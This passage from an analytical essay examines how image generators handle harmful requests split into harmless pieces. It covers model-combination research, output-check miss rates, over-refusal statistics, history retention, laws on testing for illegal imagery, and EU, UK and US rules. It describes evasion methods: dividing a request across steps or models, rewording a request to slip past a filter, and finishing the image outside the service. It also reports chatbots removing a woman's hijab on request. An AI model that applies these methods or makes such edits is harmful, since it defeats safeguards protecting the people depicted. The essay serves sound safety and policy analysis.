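Jones and colleagues measured the effect most thoroughly on code with deliberate flaws. The strong model, Claude 3 Opus, never produced what the user wanted because it nearly always refused. The weaker Llama 2 70B succeeded about 2% of the time. When the user took harmless code from Claude and had Llama alter it, the success rate was 43%. Llama succeeded only about 3% of the time when it handled both parts of the divided task, so the gain came from combining the models and not just from dividing the task. The researchers found a similar advantage for images when they used an OpenAI generator for the permitted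 part and an open model for the rest.

GPT-4 judged the code and another model wrote the programming tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to real use. The models are also all old. But the argument doesn't depend on these particular models, and the researchers found that combinations generally became more dangerous as either model improved.

Refusal training can't remove this limit. The strong generator only supplied a permitted picture, so to prevent the misuse it would have to refuse to draw empty birdcages. Training can affect only what the weaker model can do and what it refuses, and a different company may have made that model.

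It is less clear how much the strong generator matters. Jones and colleagues point out that combining models helps only users who couldn't otherwise do the whole job. Open image models have improved a lot since that paper. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the open model FLUX.1 drew both elements of nearly every harmful combination from a single prompt. Someone with such a model may not need the safer service, in which case the service adds little to the harm and even perfect refusals would prevent little of it.

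### Inside one service, the finished picture meets a check

Both arguments come mainly from work on text, and the defender has an advantage with pictures. Somebody who reads three permitted answers may be able to combine them mentally, so the dangerous whole never has to be written down and no check receives it. A picture usually does harm because other people see it, so it has to exist, and remembering a cat and a cage doesn't give anyone a photograph of a caged cat to post.

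If the user relies on the image generator to combine the parts, the output check is applied to the combined picture, whether it took two steps or 50. The third premise of the mosaic argument therefore fails, because one check covers all the parts together. An output check with perfect recall would reduce the attack success rate to zero, however the user divided the request.

If a user assembles a picture inside one service and its harm is visible, no theorem rules out a robust defense. The defense is limited by the accuracy of the output check, which developers can improve with training. This is the strongest reply to the claim that image generators can never withstand harmful requests that arrive in pieces.

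### Where that reply stops working

The first difficulty is that more prohibited pictures are left for the output check to catch. A user who divides a request may get past the chat model and the prompt check, since neither receives an openly prohibited message. OpenAI's April figures give a rough idea of the effect. In instant mode, the output check for Images 2.0 missed 87 of the 685 prohibited pictures, and the prompt check would have caught 60 of those. If division made the prompt check useless but changed nothing else, the number of prohibited pictures getting through would rise from 27 to 87 in 3,112 attempts, or from 0.87% to 2.8%. If the image model also drew the prohibited picture every time, because no single instruction gave it a reason not to, 12.7% of attempts would succeed, which is the output check's full miss rate. A user would then have a roughly even chance of getting at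 least one prohibited picture in five independent tries.

These are only illustrations, and the check might do better or worse on requests that arrive in pieces. But they show why a system's overall failure rate can be a poor guide to how it handles such requests.

More training can reduce the check's errors, but it can't settle borderline cases on which people disagree, such as the cat with its head through the bars. If a company makes the check strict enough to stop all of these, it will also block more pictures that the rules allow.

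Users can also leave the service before the last step and combine the permitted pictures in a photo editor, where the output check doesn't apply. This takes some skill and time, as faking photographs did long before image generators existed. But better source pictures make it easier, especially if the generator has matched the light and the angle.

Open-weight models remove even that obstacle, because the user can run one on a private computer to assemble the pieces. The user can leave out any output check the developer supplied. Only the effects of training on the model's weights remain, and further training can weaken those too. In tests by Friedrich and colleagues, even harmless extra training undid much of the benefit of filtered data.

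Like text, a diagram can be dangerous because of the information in it, and a reader can combine two diagrams mentally as easily as two paragraphs. When OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could produce infographics that would help a novice make dangerous substances, an expert judged a few accurate enough to be potentially helpful. If such information were spread over several permitted diagrams, no finished picture would contain all of it, and the mosaic argument would apply fully.

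In other cases, the finished picture contains no sign of the harm. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) describes tests that the Guardian ran after a French politician posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab. The newspaper asked several chatbots to do the same to an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok complied. Gemini first declined, on the grounds that it couldn't alter a person's appearance without their consent, but it drew her without the hijab when asked to make her look more "western".

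The woman in the test did not exist, so no one's consent was needed, and the results don't show that the services would have treated a real person's photograph the same way. But the output from a real photograph would have looked just as ordinary. A picture of a woman with uncovered hair breaks no rule by itself, so a check that examined only the output would have no reason to block it.

A check that also received the original photograph could detect that the hijab had been removed, but not whether the woman herself had asked for the edit. The rule in such a case is no longer a function R(x) of the picture, because it depends on a fact that might not appear in the pictures or the conversation, and that a user can lie about. More training would help a model recognize when it should ask about consent, but would not help it verify the answer.

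## What providers have to decide

A company that can't stop every prohibited picture has to decide how many harmless requests it will refuse in order to block a few more harmful ones. It also has to decide how much of its users' history to keep, how to test for pictures that are illegal to make, and how much to tell the public. The law limits some of these choices. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has barred companies from offering image generators that lack adequate safeguards against making fake sexual pictures of real people.

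### How strict should the safeguards be?

When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it published unusually clear figures on this trade-off. The table compares using the blocks alone with using both the blocks and the chat model's refusals.

| Test material | Unsafe, blocks only | Unsafe, refusals added | Over-refusal, blocks only | Over-refusal, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
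| Attacks written by people | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Attacks written by software | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts resembling real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the attacks written by people, the refusals prevented 16 unsafe results per 1,000 requests but also turned away 85 more permitted requests per 1,000. Those permitted requests probably looked suspicious because the testers were trying to get past the safeguards. On prompts resembling real use, the refusals turned away only 3 more permitted requests per 1,000, but they also prevented only 3 more unsafe results. This suggests that the chat model reacted mainly to conversations that looked like attacks.

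OpenAI has since replaced that system, and the newer evidence on over-refusal is less complete. In IMPLICIT-Bench, Nano Banana 2 returned no picture far more often than GPT Image 2, so companies still seem to differ widely in how strict they are. OpenAI's breakdown of results for Images 2.5 covers only hostile prompts, so it doesn't show how often the system refused permitted ones.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, argued for leniency in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), published in the week of that year's launch. She writes that employees of AI companies should not decide what people may create, because they easily imagine the worst use of a picture and undervalue small benefits, such as a better joke. They also rarely consider the good pictures that nobody makes because a company was afraid of the bad ones. Jang quotes a colleague's remark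 that "the safest model is the one that refuses everything", but such a model would be useless. Refusals can also cause offence. OpenAI's model had previously declined to make a person in a picture heavier, or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that something was wrong with either trait.

But the person who enjoys the freedom is often not the person who gets hurt. A user whose request fails can reword it or go elsewhere, whereas someone who appears in a fake sexual picture can't undo the harm. Public figures could opt out of OpenAI's generator, but they had to know the option existed and act on it themselves. Jang accepts part of this objection, since OpenAI chose the stricter policy whenever a decision involved children.

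The number of ordinary requests also matters. People make 4 billion images every week with OpenAI's products. Suppose, for illustration, that each image comes from a separate request, that one request in 1,000 is prohibited, and that the system wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. Even if the system caught all 4 million prohibited requests each week, it would also refuse about 40 million permitted ones.

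When a company is considering a stricter setting, it should compare the extra refusals with the extra harm prevented. Let b be the share of requests that are prohibited, Δa the fall in the attack success rate and Δo the rise in the over-refusal rate. Then

extra wrong refusals per prohibited picture prevented = Δo(1 − b) / (Δa × b)

If the stricter setting cut the attack success rate from 2% to 1% and raised over-refusal from 1.0% to 1.1%, the provider would wrongly refuse about 100 more requests for each prohibited picture it prevented (0.001 × 0.999 / (0.01 × 0.001)). In the example above, that means 40,000 fewer prohibited pictures a week and about 4 million more wrongly refused requests.

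Most people would accept 100 failed requests to prevent one fake sexual picture of a classmate, but not to prevent one unauthorised drawing of a cartoon character. A company should therefore set its strictness separately for each kind of harm. OpenAI made its 2025 classifier for uploaded photographs deliberately cautious. In the company's test, it recognised 97% of the pictures of realistic children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled as realistic children showed something else.

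Being strict about the individual parts of a request is usually a bad way to stop harmful requests that arrive in pieces. Refusing every birdcage in case the user later adds a cat would turn away parrot owners, and a determined user could still upload a photograph of a cage. A company that can tolerate only so much over-refusal would do better to be strict in the checks that cover the cat and the cage together.

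### How much should the company remember?

A monitor can connect two parts of a request only if the company has kept both. The table shows what a company gains by keeping more data and what its users give up.

| What the company can examine | What it could additionally catch | What users expose |
|---|---|---|
| The latest instruction and the picture it changes | Parts that come together in one picture | The current request |
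| The whole session | Stories or instructions spread over several pictures | Everything they wrote or uploaded in that session |
| The account's history | Parts requested on different days, and repeated attempts | Months of photographs and conversations |
| Links between accounts | One person using several accounts | Details that identify them, such as devices or payments |

Long histories help providers detect persistent users. Without records from earlier sessions, a monitor can't distinguish one person who fails 20 times in 20 new sessions from 20 people who each fail once. Staff can also use a history to trace how a prohibited picture was produced, which can help the company fix the weakness.

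But nearly everything in those histories is innocent, and much of it is private. People upload pictures of their children, their skin conditions and products they haven't announced. At 4 billion images a week, keeping 30 days of output would mean storing about 17 billion pictures, which employees might misuse or thieves might steal. If software flagged one in 10,000 images, staff would have to review 400,000 a week.

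To enforce a rule about what a single picture may show, a provider often needs to check only the previous picture and the latest instruction, even across sessions. If a user makes an empty birdcage on Monday and comes back on Friday to put a cat in it, the generator needs the picture of the cage, so the provider can check that picture too. A long history matters more when the parts never appear together in one picture, as with dangerous instructions spread over several diagrams.

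A company could therefore keep long histories only for the most serious harms of that kind. It could also store a risk score for each session and delete the pictures. Deleting them protects privacy better but makes mistakes harder to correct. If the company suspends an illustrator because of 12 high scores after deleting the drawings behind them, nobody can check whether the scores were fair.

Chat products and programming interfaces call for different answers. In a chat product, an account usually belongs to one person, and the company already stores the conversation so the user can continue it. A programming interface can treat each call as a separate request, in which case the developer's program keeps the history and sends only what the next call needs. For an edit, that includes the picture, so the provider can still check the picture and the instruction together, but it can't check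 a comic as a whole if each panel arrives in a separate call.

Accounts are also less informative on a programming interface, because one developer's account may serve thousands of people. If the provider combined all the requests on that account, it might connect unrelated ones, such as one customer's cat and another's cage. Suspending the account would cut off everyone who uses the developer's app. The provider could ask developers to attach a code to each request that distinguishes their users without naming them, or it could require developers to monitor sessions themselves. With codes, the provider learns more about people who may never have heard of it. If developers do the monitoring, people could still get harmful requests through in pieces by using a less careful developer's app.

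### How can a company test for pictures that are illegal to make?

Testers measure an attack success rate by trying to obtain prohibited pictures, and with child sexual abuse imagery, a successful test can be a crime. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that British law bans making or possessing such images in any context, so developers and child protection groups can't test models for them directly. Most companies have had to rely on indirect methods, which the institute calls imperfect.

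Indirect tests are particularly weak for divided requests. A company could give a test version of its system a harmless rule, like the one about cats and birdcages, and measure how often divided requests get past it. That would show whether the checks receive all the parts and can connect them, but not whether they can detect the illegal material itself.

The British government decided to create a legal exception for testing. In November 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) proposed that it cover tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as child abuse material. In the House of Lords debate later that month, a supporter of the amendments said that testers could be prosecuted for illegal images they created (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

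Parliament passed the change, but that alone does not protect testers. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, let the Secretary of State create the defence through regulations. The defence would cover only people the Secretary of State has authorised, and the regulations could set conditions, charge fees and make it an offence to break the conditions. The government does not appear to have made these regulations by early December 2026. Unless it has, a British company that runs a direct test can't rely on this defence.

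According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and helps remove abuse images online. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the plan but said testing should be mandatory. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to take part.

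There are also good reasons to keep such testing rare. Each successful attempt creates an abusive image, which may resemble a real child, could leak, and can distress the person who has to confirm it. AISI says testing conditions must prevent leaks, set clear limits and protect the researchers' wellbeing. A test with thousands of attempts would measure the failure rate more precisely but could also produce many more illegal images. Testers might do better to stop after the first few successes, since those are enough to show that the safeguards need work.

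Tests involving adults can also be illegal. The British list of offences that the new defence may cover includes creating a fake intimate image of an adult and asking someone else to create one. A company could probably avoid the problem in these tests by using invented people or consenting volunteers, but it has no such option in tests involving children.

### Does the law accept imperfect safeguards?

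The European Union's new rules apply to general image generators as well as apps made for "nudifying" photographs. They began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. They cover child sexual abuse material, and realistic pictures that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent.

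The text of the amended Article 5, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans the sale or launch of a system in two situations. The first is when the system's purpose is to make such material. The second applies to a general generator if both of these conditions hold:

1. Its design, training or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
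2. It lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A general image generator that occasionally fails is therefore not automatically illegal. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. It lists refusal training, data cleaning, prompt checks, output controls and abuse detection among the possible measures, but doesn't require a company to use all of them.

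Neither the article nor the introduction sets a maximum failure rate, so a test result such as OpenAI's 0.52% for sexual content with Images 2.5 can't show whether a system complies. "Reliably prevent" in the article also sounds stricter than "sufficiently reduce" in the introduction. Courts use such introductions to interpret EU laws, but only the article is binding, and the ban is too new for any court to have settled how strict it is.

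The rules give more guidance on requests that arrive in pieces, though they don't use that phrase. Companies must take into account reasonably foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification. A series of ordinary editing messages needs no modification, and researchers have published work on such attacks since 2024. A company that had tested only single prompts would probably struggle to argue that its safeguards were adequate.

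During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that companies with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their systems, particularly open-source ones. The final rules mostly adopt this position, but a company can't call its safeguards adequate if it ignored an obvious way around them. The rules also take into account how a company releases its system, since it can repair an output check on its own website overnight but can't retrieve copies of model weights it has published.

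The ban also doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, or edits to an existing intimate photograph that reveal nothing more, such as brightening it. It wouldn't apply to the removal of a hijab in the Guardian's tests either, because the result shows no intimate parts. A company that wants to prevent such edits has to make and enforce its own rule.

EU negotiators agreed on the ban after what Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* describes as global outrage over non-consensual nudes made with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission had already opened separate investigations into X under older laws in January 2026. Both covered whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of the content Grok was producing, as well as how quickly it removed pictures afterwards.

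X responded that month by announcing that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This restriction is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on consent, because the system doesn't have to guess what the person in the photograph wants. But it also stops a swimwear shop from editing a picture of its own model. The restriction covers only one kind of edit, and the weakness that Axios reported in July showed that the wider problem remained.

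American federal law puts less pressure on image generators. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* contrasts this focus on pictures already online with the EU's focus on the systems that make them. A company could meet the 48-hour deadline without improving its image model, and a generator that doesn't host users' posts may have no removal duty.

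The new British offence for AI image tools is also narrower than the EU ban. It will apply to people who make, adapt, possess or supply tools for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the law, says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers whose models others misuse. The EU ban is therefore stricter for a general image generator with weak safeguards.

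### What should the company publish?

A single failure rate can make the wrong generator look safer. The following invented figures compare two companies that both enforce the birdcage rule.

| Result | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step attacks that succeed on a fixed test | 2% | 4% |
| Multi-step attacks that succeed after testers study the safeguards | 30% | 10% |
| Permitted multi-step requests refused or blocked | 15% | 1% |

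Company A's safeguards are easier to get around and much more annoying to use, but the company would look twice as safe if only the first row were published. Perhaps its safeguards stop any long conversation that mentions a cat. That would catch the attacks on the fixed test along with many harmless requests, but a tester could get past it by writing "tabby" instead. Customers and regulators need all three rows to see these problems.

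In 2025, OpenAI published two of the necessary measures together, unsafe results and over-refusal, but it did not report multi-step requests separately. Its method would also need some changes to measure those requests well. The company turned thousands of its testers' conversations into automated tests and replayed them. If the system now responds differently to the second message in a recorded series of edits, the third may make no sense. The attack then fails, although a person would have noticed the change and tried something else.

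Companies have reasons to hesitate before publishing detailed test results. Attackers could use a detailed report to find the weakest safeguards. Skilled testers are expensive and find more failures, so a company that hires them can look less safe than a rival that publishes an easy test or nothing at all. A company may also worry about liability, because a published failure rate is evidence that it knew about the weakness.

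The legal worry is weaker than it seems, because EU rules already require companies to consider misuse they know about or could reasonably foresee, whether or not they publish it. Companies also have to show that their safeguards work, and they can hardly do that without measuring how often the safeguards fail.

The risk of helping attackers depends mostly on how much detail companies publish. An attacker learns very little from knowing that 10% of adaptive attacks succeed, but a great deal from the conversations in which they succeeded. Companies could publish the success rates and the number of attempts, keep the conversations private, and describe specific weaknesses only after fixing them. Unfair comparisons between companies are harder to prevent. An outside organisation could run the same secret test on every generator, but the public would have to trust it to choose prompts and judge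 the pictures well.
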